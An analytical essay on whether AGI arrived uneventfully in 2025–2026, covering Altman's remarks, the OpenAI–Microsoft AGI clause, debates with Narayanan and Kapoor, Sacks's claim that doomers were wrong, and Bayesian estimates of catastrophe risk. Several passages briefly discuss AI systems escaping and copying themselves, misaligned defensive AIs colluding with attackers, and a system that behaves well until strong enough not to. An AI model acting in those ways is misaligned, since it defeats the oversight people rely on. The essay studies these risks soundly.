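In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Six months earlier, he had predicted a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence. "Singularity" is an old term for the point at which technology changes too fast for people to foresee what comes next. Altman found the world so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be", noting that people still died of disease and robots did not yet walk the streets.

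Much of the essay describes very rapid change. Altman expected systems in 2026 that could work out new insights, and perhaps robots in 2027 that could do real-world tasks. He wrote that scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive. He called the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", an early form of the loop I. J. Good described in 1959. If AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month, he wrote, progress would "obviously be quite different".

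Altman thought people would nevertheless cope, because progress follows "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential looks this way from every point on it. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every year, it is always about a thousand times its level ten years earlier and about a thousandth of its level ten years later. But each year also adds as much as all the earlier years put together, so a smooth curve can still bring enormous change quickly. An exponential eventually overwhelms people if they can absorb only a fixed amount of change each year, but never does if they can absorb a fixed percentage. He assumed something like the latter, since he wrote that expectations and capabilities would rise equally quickly, but his evidence was how people had adapted to earlier, slower changes.

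Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and expects superintelligence to go badly by default, replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He called the present quiet the "calm before the storm" and argued that the world looks weird once something is built, not when people are close to building it. Altman had reassured readers that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz pointed out that people did these things in 1000 BCE too. He agreed that humans can adapt to a great deal, but said they can't adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they live on.

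Altman's plan was to solve alignment first, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz objected that the essay has nothing on how to solve alignment, and that the two steps conflict. If every AI acts on what humanity collectively wants, it is hard to see how each user can also have much freedom in using it. The essay ends with the wish that we may scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Altman had predicted at DealBook that AGI would be uneventful, but he only hoped that superintelligence would be, and that hope depended on somebody solving alignment first.

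### AGI "went whooshing by"

In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z in autumn 2025, Altman said that AGI would "go whooshing by" and that societies adapt better than anyone expects. But he warned that although AI had not yet produced "a really scary giant risk", that "doesn't mean it never will" (quoted in Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready*). He expected "some bad stuff" to happen.

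In December 2025, Altman suggested to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, at least so far. Kantrowitz published his write-up, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), on the 18th. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as saying, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," though he also spoke of a "fuzzy period" in which some people thought AGI had been built and others did not yet.

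Altman was proposing how to use a word. He did not report any new model or test result that had crossed a threshold. He also said that "we never defined" AGI, which is odd coming from OpenAI's chief executive, because the company's charter defines it. The systems of December 2025 clearly did not meet that definition, though a definition that everybody ignores may be as good as none. AGI had arrived only in the weak sense, while OpenAI had promised to build AGI in the charter's sense and to make sure it benefited everyone.

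Altman then suggested that people turn their attention to superintelligence, which he defined as a system that could do a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, "even with the assistance of AI". The last condition is demanding. Mowshowitz had described how, in chess, a human and a program together could for a while beat the program alone, until the human no longer added anything. Altman's superintelligence would have reached that stage in running a country.

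A system that runs a large company better than any human would presumably also outdo humans at most of the office work inside it. So the ability to do without people, which the charter had included in its definition of AGI, was now largely part of what Altman meant by superintelligence. In his later vocabulary, the old warnings about AGI are therefore best compared with superintelligence, which by his own account nobody had built yet.

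### The contract

For most of this time, billions of dollars also depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Simon Willison (2026) traces the arrangement from there in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, as the charter defined it, and VentureBeat reported that any such system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. At Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked Altman whether this put the relationship at risk. He answered that the board would need time to reconsider, and that he hoped OpenAI would go on selling its products.

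In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, the two companies added a second test, called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its AI could earn the maximum profits due to investors, which The Decoder puts at $92 billion for Microsoft at the time. Later reports put the total for early investors at about $100 billion. The AI only had to be capable of earning the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method used to determine whether it was.

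A profit test measures something different from the charter's definition of AGI. A dull product might pass it with a billion paying customers, while an AI that could do anybody's job might not if competitors sold the same thing at cost.

The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power with Microsoft, which wanted to remove it. Some Microsoft executives had always thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Futurism. Such an agent would not have met the charter's definition by itself, because programming is only one occupation.

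On 28 October 2025 the companies weakened the clause. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would now cover models built after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though those last rights would expire in 2030 anyway. In *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*, The Decoder complained that nobody outside the companies knew who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

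The panel soon became irrelevant. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still ran to 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force. From then on, a declaration of AGI had no contractual effect between the two companies.

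### Why Altman might have said it

Beebom reported that many analysts thought OpenAI's contract with Microsoft motivated the DealBook remarks. If AGI is modest and arrives soon, OpenAI can soon declare it and get out of its obligations. The timing fits, since Altman made all of the 2024 and 2025 remarks while the contract's AGI clause was in force. But in January 2025 he denied that OpenAI had built AGI, when hinting that it had would have put pressure on Microsoft, and Willison's history of the clause records no declaration of AGI. Altman also kept telling interviewers that nobody knows what AGI means, which would not help OpenAI enforce the clause.

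Others thought Altman wanted to keep the public and legislators calm. In August 2025, after he had called AGI "not a super-useful term", Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, described such talk as "a way for the company to steer clear of regulation" (quoted from Fortune in the newsletter enlightenedspectator). Mowshowitz likewise found it hard not to read "The Gentle Singularity" as a request not to regulate OpenAI. VentureBeat noted that Altman's tone had softened just after OpenAI replaced most of a board focused on the dangers of AGI. This explanation accounts for the soothing passages better than for the rest, since someone who only wanted to calm people would probably not announce that takeoff had started.

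Or he may simply have changed his mind. By mid-2025 hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day and life was much the same, which is decent evidence that broad ability alone doesn't transform society quickly. He made the same argument in several settings over two years, and revised it when it became less comfortable. In early 2026 he said that takeoff would be "faster" than he had thought, which he found "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. By September he was calling AGI an irrelevant marketing term, but also telling Axios (2026) that the next models would be "sobering for everybody".

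These motives can coexist, and a person can sincerely believe what benefits him. None of them settles whether Altman was right. His motives matter where listeners have to take his word, for instance about models that only OpenAI's staff have seen. They matter much less for the claim that AI had changed daily life surprisingly little by 2025, which anybody could check, or for the claim that the danger comes later, which rests on arguments that Bostrom had made while owning no shares in OpenAI.

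### Whether progress would rest at AGI

Mowshowitz raised a more basic objection in March 2025, after Altman compared AGI to the transistor, as something cheap, plentiful and built into everything. The comparison treats AGI as a standard commodity, as if intelligence came in a fixed "human-level" grade and stayed there. Mowshowitz argued that there is no such fixed level. People differ enormously in what they can do, so even AI that stayed roughly human-level would vary greatly in value, and he saw no reason for progress to stop there.

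He granted that the first product to deserve the name AGI might come out and most people might hardly notice, but he thought this would be a stage lasting a few months on the way to something else. Altman's own essay supports this view, since it describes an early, "larval" form of self-improvement and raises the possibility of doing a decade of research in a month.

The best reply is that AI's effects depend on how people use it as well as on what it can do. Even if AI keeps improving without pause, hospitals, courts and building firms may take years to reorganise around it, and a product changes very little if nobody has learned to use it. Some of the evidence comes from Mowshowitz himself, who said AI's effects in 2025 were mild mostly because people weren't trying things. He admitted that even he, who writes about AI for a living, hadn't found the time to work out everything OpenAI's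 o3 model could do for him.

Slow adoption will probably make AGI matter less to most people, for a while, than its abilities would suggest. But it doesn't give us much reason to expect a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. The length of that gap depends on how quickly the few companies that build AI adopt it themselves, and they have the most to gain from using each new model to develop the next one.

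## Spring 2025: o3 and the argument that AGI is not a milestone

On 16 April 2025, eight months before Altman suggested that AGI had already arrived, OpenAI released o3, a model it had trained to search the web and run code while working through a problem. "I think it is AGI, seriously," the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that day in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, on his blog Marginal Revolution. He dismissed benchmarks and suggested that readers ask o3 lots of questions, then ask themselves "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?"

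The next day, in *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He had asked it why the painter David Burliuk's early works sell for more than his late ones, and he thought it answered better than human experts, even though he had talked to the man at the centre of the Burliuk market. He also liked its answer on how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He admitted that o3 made mistakes and that people could trip it up with questions that humans find simple. He didn't mind if readers refused to call it AGI.

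Cowen's questions are a fair test of breadth but little else. They call for a short essay on a subject where experts disagree and errors are hard to spot. o3's answers could convince someone who expected AGI to resemble a very well-read research assistant that it had arrived, but they couldn't show whether o3 matched Gubrud's machines, which could run a mine or plan a battle. Cowen's claim therefore concerns AGI in the weak sense.

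He also wrote that AGI was "not much of a social event per se", because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. He did not expect securities prices to move much, since investors had already allowed for rapid progress and probably didn't care about 16 April in particular. That is sensible, but it means we could learn almost nothing about o3 from share prices, which would stay flat whether o3 was AGI that investors had seen coming or just another good product. Neither post draws a conclusion about catastrophe, but Cowen did in August, when he endorsed a post by David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI.

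### Jagged AGI

In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus complained that Cowen had not engaged with any published definition of AGI or explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. Much of the post is about Cowen's character, but the second complaint is a good one, because a critic can't check a standard of "I know it when I see it."

Marcus also listed errors. The researcher Colin Fraser found that o3 got about 87% of his addition problems right, where a calculator would get all of them. Transluce, a company that studies how models reason, published many examples of o3 making things up. Another test, the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, is meant to measure whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems without relying on memory. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats that score as conclusive evidence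 against Cowen, but concedes that a human-level score would not have shown that o3 was AGI.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a position in between. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that he didn't know whether o3 was AGI, but that people could credibly see it as "Jagged AGI". He meant that it was superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, yet so unreliable that people often needed expertise to find out where it worked. Marcus replied that he had long called the same thing "pointillistic". He said that a model does well when a request closely resembles its training data and often fails when the request differs in some subtle way.

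Mollick and Marcus agreed about the pattern but disagreed about whether it should be called AGI. The arguments about catastrophe depend less on the name than on which skills are missing and how long they stay missing. As long as a system needs an expert to catch its mistakes, it depends on people, and that dependence is a real protection.

The jaggedness of AI's abilities might disappear quickly once it starts to shrink. Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debated this in April 2025 in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspected that most of the unreliability came from one or two missing skills, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from a few examples. If a developer fixed those, many weaknesses could disappear together. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it more likely that AI would have to learn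 the unusual cases in each kind of work by doing that work inside real organisations. He added that the newest models seemed to be getting more jagged, because they had improved most on tasks where answers are clearly right or wrong.

### No threshold

The day before o3 came out, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, and not to a new species with plans of its own. In May they discussed o3 in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that it wasn't crazy to think o3 was AGI, but that "this says more about AGI than o3".

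Narayanan and Kapoor asked readers to imagine a later model with o3's design but far greater competence, one that always finds the right web page and runs whatever code it needs. It beats any human at chess by downloading a chess program. A model that can do this can also use a calculator, so it would no longer get Fraser's sums wrong. Such a system would plausibly meet several definitions of AGI. Like GPT-4, though, it would not retain what users taught it unless the developer retrained it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to fail badly at many real jobs, especially where mistakes are expensive. When they wrote, nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel.

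Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could miss the explosion and because the weapon had immediate effects on the war. They argue that AGI has neither property. Researchers who define it by test scores get systems that are good at tests. Those who define it by humanlike inner workings can't observe those workings well enough to tell whether a system qualifies. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance at paid work. Narayanan and Kapoor find this definition more useful, but they point out that such performance depends on the world as well as the machine. However clever an AI is, it can't outperform a medical researcher if society won't let it run large experiments on people. By the charter's definition, people could recognise AGI only after using it widely.

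The argument from slow adoption explains why AI's effects would lag behind its abilities. After a developer improves a model, somebody has to turn it into a product, users have to learn the product, and organisations and laws have to change around it. A better model speeds up only part of this process. AI as Normal Technology notes in a later post that American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year. At 3%, an economy doubles in about 23 years and becomes 19 times larger in a century, so it can change enormously without growing unusually fast in any single year.

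### What a declaration is worth as evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that a company's declaration of AGI will have "no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers, or safety". Companies can choose their definition, and they have strong commercial reasons to announce success. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, safety depends most on what people let the system do, which the announcement leaves out.

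If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a company is about as likely to declare AGI whether the catastrophe argument is sound or not. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the declaration if the argument is sound divided by its probability if the argument is not, is therefore about 1. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% before the announcement should still put it at 10% afterwards.

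Narayanan and Kapoor expect calm at first whether or not anyone declares AGI, because adoption takes decades. Their best-known opponents also expect calm at first, so calm after a declaration is little reason for comfort. Those opponents wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In November 2025, members of the two groups jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, things "would not be normal at all".

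So both groups expected an uneventful arrival of AGI in the weak sense. Suppose a quiet first few years are 95% likely if the catastrophe argument is sound and 99% likely if it isn't. Seeing those quiet years then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.96, which lowers an estimate of 10% to about 9.6%. The figures are only illustrative, but anyone who argues for a much larger fall has to explain why the catastrophe argument predicted trouble that early. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about their own view. When interest in their work surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, they called the surge "strange", since they had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept improving rapidly.

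"No implications" is too strong for some announcements. If a company defined AGI as a system that could do its own AI research, and outsiders could confirm that it had built one, the announcement would be important for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, because they want early warning of recursive self-improvement and complain that definitions of AGI don't capture it. They write that a company might have AGI and be far from self-improvement, or be close to self-improvement without having AGI.

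### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor base their own view that catastrophe is unlikely on a distinction between capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power, the ability to change the environment. They illustrate it with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which covers both what the AI can do, such as proving unsolved theorems, and what people let it do, such as ordering materials or directing experiments. Proving theorems is a capability, but ordering materials also requires permission, which people can withhold however capable the system is. They expect companies to withhold it when oversight is inadequate, because badly supervised AI is bad for business, and they want regulation to reinforce this where necessary.

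If they are right, intelligence alone is not enough to establish the third premise of the catastrophe argument, that the machines could prevail. For example, a highly intelligent system on a sealed computer has no effect on the outside world if nobody acts on its answers.

The distinction is less clear for skills that can be used to gain access. A system that is very good at finding security flaws or at persuading people may gain permissions that nobody meant to grant, and people can't choose good safeguards without knowing how capable the system is. Narayanan partly allows for this. He told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on this being difficult. He would prefer weak models to escape first, so that the rest of the world builds up defences before strong ones escape.

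That plan needs the defences to keep pace. Cotra doubted they would if the AI systems used for defence were misaligned and worked with the attackers. Narayanan acknowledged he was assuming that defenders would come out ahead and that there would be some warning if they didn't. He thought a lack of warning would most likely mean people had not measured the right things.

People also give AI power that they could withhold. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, oliviahelens points out that the American armed forces already use AI widely and that many people let it answer their messages unsupervised. She also argues that intelligence and power have usually gone together, because the most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they can hire physicists. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone trusted it with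 consequential decisions. That would screen out incompetent systems, but a system that behaved well only until it was strong enough not to, as Bostrom described, would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can handle during development and use.

Kapoor and Narayanan call their framework "as much a prescription as a prediction", which helps explain why they and their critics argue about different things. As a prescription it has wide support, though it protects people only if they follow it. In their joint essay with the *AI 2027* authors, both sides say that current AI should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.

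### How a few users could be enough

Capability could turn into power without broad adoption only if a small number of users were enough. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Scott Alexander and others behind *AI 2027*, names three candidates: the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The companies matter most because they are lightly regulated, they are good at using AI, and little stops them from using their newest model immediately.

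Several further things would have to be true for this route to end in catastrophe:

- AI would have to speed up AI research a great deal before shortages of chips, data or experiments slowed it down again.
- What the resulting system learned inside the company would have to work in the messier world outside.
- The system would have to get hold of resources out there, because people gave it access or because they couldn't stop it.
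- Its aims would have to differ from those of the people in charge of it, or those people would have to want something terrible.

Kapoor and Narayanan mostly attack the middle two conditions. In September 2025 they answered that a system can't remove limits that lie outside it by improving its own design. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where errors can kill people. Alexander and his colleagues reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the amount of real-world practice a system needs depends on how efficiently it learns. They see no reason why AI should stay worse at this than people. They seem right on this narrow point, since teenagers show that such learning is possible, though not that any developer is close to building it. Kapoor and Narayanan declined to answer the reply point by point, but they admitted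 in a footnote that their entire thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

Cotra argued that Narayanan was asking when AI would have transformed every job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, while she was asking when the first explosive consequence would happen anywhere, which depends on the least cautious. Suppose a thousand organisations each have a 1% chance, in any year, of handing serious control to an AI without proper checks. A typical one would go decades without doing so. Yet about ten would do it in the first year, and if they decide independently, the chance that none would is roughly one in 23,000. So some organisations could be reckless early even if the average one adopts AI slowly, and slow adoption protects against catastrophe only if one reckless user can't do irreparable damage.

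The two sides disagreed about how fast doctors were adopting AI. Alexander and his colleagues cited a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also reported that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. That last figure supports their view of how thoroughly ordinary people use AI, but it has little bearing on the companies that build it.

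Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption does not protect against misuse by attackers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with their account of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the arguments about jobs and misuse had always been separate. An attacker, they wrote, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". On their account, then, a calm labour market is no evidence either way about the danger of misuse. That danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, and on how well society prepares, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They oppose strict limits on releasing models, partly because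 rivals would match any restricted model within months.

Narayanan had told Cotra what would change his mind about sudden effects. If outsiders could see inside AI companies and saw AI systems doing the work of team leaders, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money, he would count that as "really strong evidence". A general personal assistant that worked well enough for him to use would also shift his view. Both wanted companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally, since the public can't otherwise check whether the change has begun there.

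In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026 that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred. He still held that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, but listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the matters on which society needs evidence.

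## August 2025: from an uneventful arrival to the claim that the catastrophe arguments failed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it disappointed many people. Two days later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. "Doomer" is a mostly unfriendly name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

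Altman had said only that AGI would matter less than people expected, and Narayanan and Kapoor had said that we can learn nothing about safety from a declaration of AGI. Sacks went further and said that events had proved the doomers wrong. In his full post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints, he wrote that they had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become an all-knowing "godlike superintelligence". He said the opposite was happening, with the leading models scoring similarly on benchmarks, companies overtaking one another with new releases, and models specialising in areas such as coding or maths.

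### Signs that nobody had pulled ahead

Similar scores are good evidence that no company had achieved a rapid takeoff by August 2025, because such a company's model would have scored far above the rest. But they are weak evidence about whether one ever will, because companies that use much the same chips, data and methods will get similar results until something changes, whether or not a takeoff is coming. Benchmarks also make differences near the top of the scale look small. A model that answers 97% of the questions correctly makes 40% fewer mistakes than one that answers 95%, but their bars on a chart are nearly equal.

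Sacks argued that companies couldn't keep overtaking each other if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. He was right, but his argument rules out only a takeoff that has already happened. Axios added that Google came to dominate a search industry that had seemed well established, so the early state of a technology market is a poor guide to how it ends up, and one company could still pull far ahead.

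The claim about specialisation was doubtful even then, because one model's skill at maths had apparently come with skill at coding. In *AI #129* (2025), his newsletter for that week, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on an experimental model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI found that the model was also its best at competitive programming, and used it unchanged in a system that placed sixth among the human contestants in the programming olympiad.

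Sacks also quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" instead of a single dominant AGI that turns everyone into paperclips. This challenges the third premise of the catastrophe argument, that the machines could prevail. If one company's AI turned on people, other companies' AIs could help to stop it. But that works only if the other AIs don't turn on people too. If every company trains its models in much the same way, they may all go wrong in the same way, and competition gives each company a reason to cut its testing short. The objection is serious, but GPT-5's release provided little evidence for it.

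Sacks's most relevant observation may have been that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", which Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, singled out as perhaps his most critical point. People had to give the models context, prompt them heavily, check their output and repeat the process. If he was right, the models of August 2025 fell well short of AGI in the strong sense. That is a good reason not to fear those particular models, but it also means that nobody had yet built the kind of system the catastrophe arguments are about.

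Sacks was more cautious in the rest of the post than in its opening line. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that there was no guarantee that power would stay spread out. He worried about a different dystopia, in which corporations and the state combine to censor and control people, and he liked competition largely because it made that harder.

### Overhyped, or already here

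Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole statement on Marginal Revolution and endorsed it. He wrote that he was "quite pleased with GPT-5", but he thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian".

Cowen had announced in April that AGI was here. Sacks wrote in August that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Both thought the extreme scenarios had lost support, but they apparently disagreed about whether AGI, the supposed cause of those scenarios, existed.

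The four quiet months after April were a short test of the idea that disaster comes soon after AGI only if Cowen was right that AGI had arrived. Sacks suggested that AGI was still mostly hype, so he couldn't count the absence of a catastrophe against a theory about what happens after AGI. Mowshowitz complained in *AI #129* that Sacks kept declaring victory because "the predicted consequences of things that haven't happened yet, haven't happened yet." Sacks could still argue that progress was slower than the doomers had predicted, which would be a reason to expect any catastrophe later and to hope that people would use the extra time well.

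Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, made a narrower claim, about timing. He called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz replied in September in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025). He compared Krishnan to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war is growing, sees no war by 1911, and concludes that the danger has passed. His other example was someone who hears in November 2019 that Covid is coming and decides in February 2020 that it was a false alarm because nobody he knows has caught it.

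These comparisons show that a quiet period doesn't necessarily refute a warning, but Mowshowitz chose two warnings that came true. Many others didn't, and quiet years should lower confidence in a warning. Suppose the warning in 1906 meant a 7% chance of war each year, or about an even chance over ten years. If the warning was right, the chance of five years without war was about 70%. Someone who gave the warning a 50% chance of being right, and who thought war nearly impossible otherwise, should have lowered that 50% to about 41% by 1911. Those five years would have refuted a warning of war within six months.

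Mowshowitz accepted this point about dates. He thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but unreasonable over the longer periods that matter for policy. He also criticized forecasters on his own side. Dario Amodei had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz put the real figure at about 40%, and lower for code that goes into use, and said the missed prediction should make people trust Anthropic's projections less.

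He agreed with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, about GPT-5 itself. Miles thought that OpenAI had overhyped the model and bungled the launch, but that its performance was roughly in line with the existing trend. "Not much of an update," he wrote. GPT-5 looked like a small step partly because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, including o3, and each had already made some of the improvement.

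### Two hypotheses about catastrophe

People often express their worry about AI as p(doom), the probability that it causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Amodei, 10% to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these people mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Axios also reports that many researchers think doom becomes more likely with the arrival of AGI, which it calls "the forerunner to superintelligence". We can't tell from a p(doom) alone whether someone expects the danger to come with AGI or with superintelligence, so we can't use it to work out how they should respond if AGI arrives uneventfully.

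Two hypotheses make the difference clear.

- **Hypothesis A:** once AI has human-level generality, which is AGI in the weak sense, a takeoff or a disaster soon follows.
- **Hypothesis B:** disaster follows by default from AGI in the strong sense, but broad competence alone doesn't bring it on or lead quickly to something that does.

Hypothesis A includes the bridging premise, that superintelligence comes soon after human-level AI, and its waiting period begins when the weak kind of AGI arrives. Under hypothesis B, the waiting period begins later. A person can give some credence to each. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly argued for something like B, but they also expected events to move quickly enough to give A some support.

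Sacks's argument is about hypothesis A. Uneventful months after the arrival of broadly competent AI are evidence against A, but they provide little evidence about B, because the conditions that would test B have not yet occurred.

### The arithmetic of an uneventful arrival

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation counts for or against a hypothesis. If an observation is a fifth as likely when a hypothesis is true as when it is false, seeing it divides the odds of the hypothesis by five.

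With more than two hypotheses, it is easier to multiply the starting probability of each by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose someone starts with 10% on A, 20% on B and 70% on neither. Suppose also that an uneventful arrival has a probability of 0.20 if A is true, 0.97 if B is true and 0.98 if neither is.

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of an uneventful arrival | Product | After |
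| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 0.20 | 0.020 | 2.2% |
| B | 20% | 0.97 | 0.194 | 21.6% |
| Neither | 70% | 0.98 | 0.686 | 76.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.900 | 100% |

A falls from 10% to about 2% and B rises to about 22%, so the combined risk falls from 30% to about 24%.

B becomes more probable only because A loses most of its share, which B and "neither" divide between them. An uneventful arrival was slightly less likely under B than under "neither", so the odds of B against "neither" fall slightly, from 0.286 to 0.283.

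Sacks's headline encourages readers to apply A's ratio to B as well. Someone who treats A and B as a single view, "the doomer view", with a starting probability of 30%, and gives an uneventful arrival a probability of 0.20 under that view, will conclude that the risk has fallen to 8%, a third of the correct answer on these figures. The mistake is to lower B's probability because a disaster it didn't predict failed to happen.

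These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting each time from a total risk of 30%.

| Change from the first calculation | A after | B after | Total risk after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.2% | 21.6% | 23.8% |
| An uneventful arrival is impossible under A | 0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| It has probability 0.60 under A | 6.4% | 20.6% | 27.0% |
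| It has probability 0.80 under B | 2.3% | 18.5% | 20.8% |
| Start with A at 25% and B at 5% | 6.4% | 6.2% | 12.6% |
| Start with A at 1% and B at 29% | 0.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% |

Even if A were completely refuted, the risk would still be 22%. How someone initially split their fear between A and B matters much more than how strongly A is refuted. Two people can start with the same p(doom) and reasonably reach very different estimates after the same quiet year, because someone who feared almost only A should feel much safer, while someone who always believed B should hardly change their estimate.

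The figure of 0.20 depends on what "soon" means in A and on when AGI arrived. If A means a takeoff within weeks, 0.20 was too high by August 2025, whether one counts from Cowen's o3 or from the models of 2023. If A allows five or six years, as in the moderate takeoff that Scott Alexander described in 2016, 0.60 or more would be a better estimate. If AGI hadn't arrived at all, as Sacks seemed to think, the observation hadn't happened yet and the probability of A should have stayed near 10%.

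A critic could also challenge the figure of 0.97 by arguing that if B were true, weaker systems would already show clear signs of trouble, such as serious attempts to escape control. That would justify something like the 0.80 in the table, and the total would then drop by nine points instead of six. But this challenge requires an argument about what weak systems reveal about strong ones, and Sacks didn't make one.

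### Whether the worriers retreated to superintelligence

Hypothesis B can look like an excuse from people who warned about AGI, saw it arrive without a catastrophe, and now say they meant superintelligence. If they added this stronger requirement after the models arrived, then B is an after-the-fact revision of a failed theory, and its starting probability should be lower than 20%.

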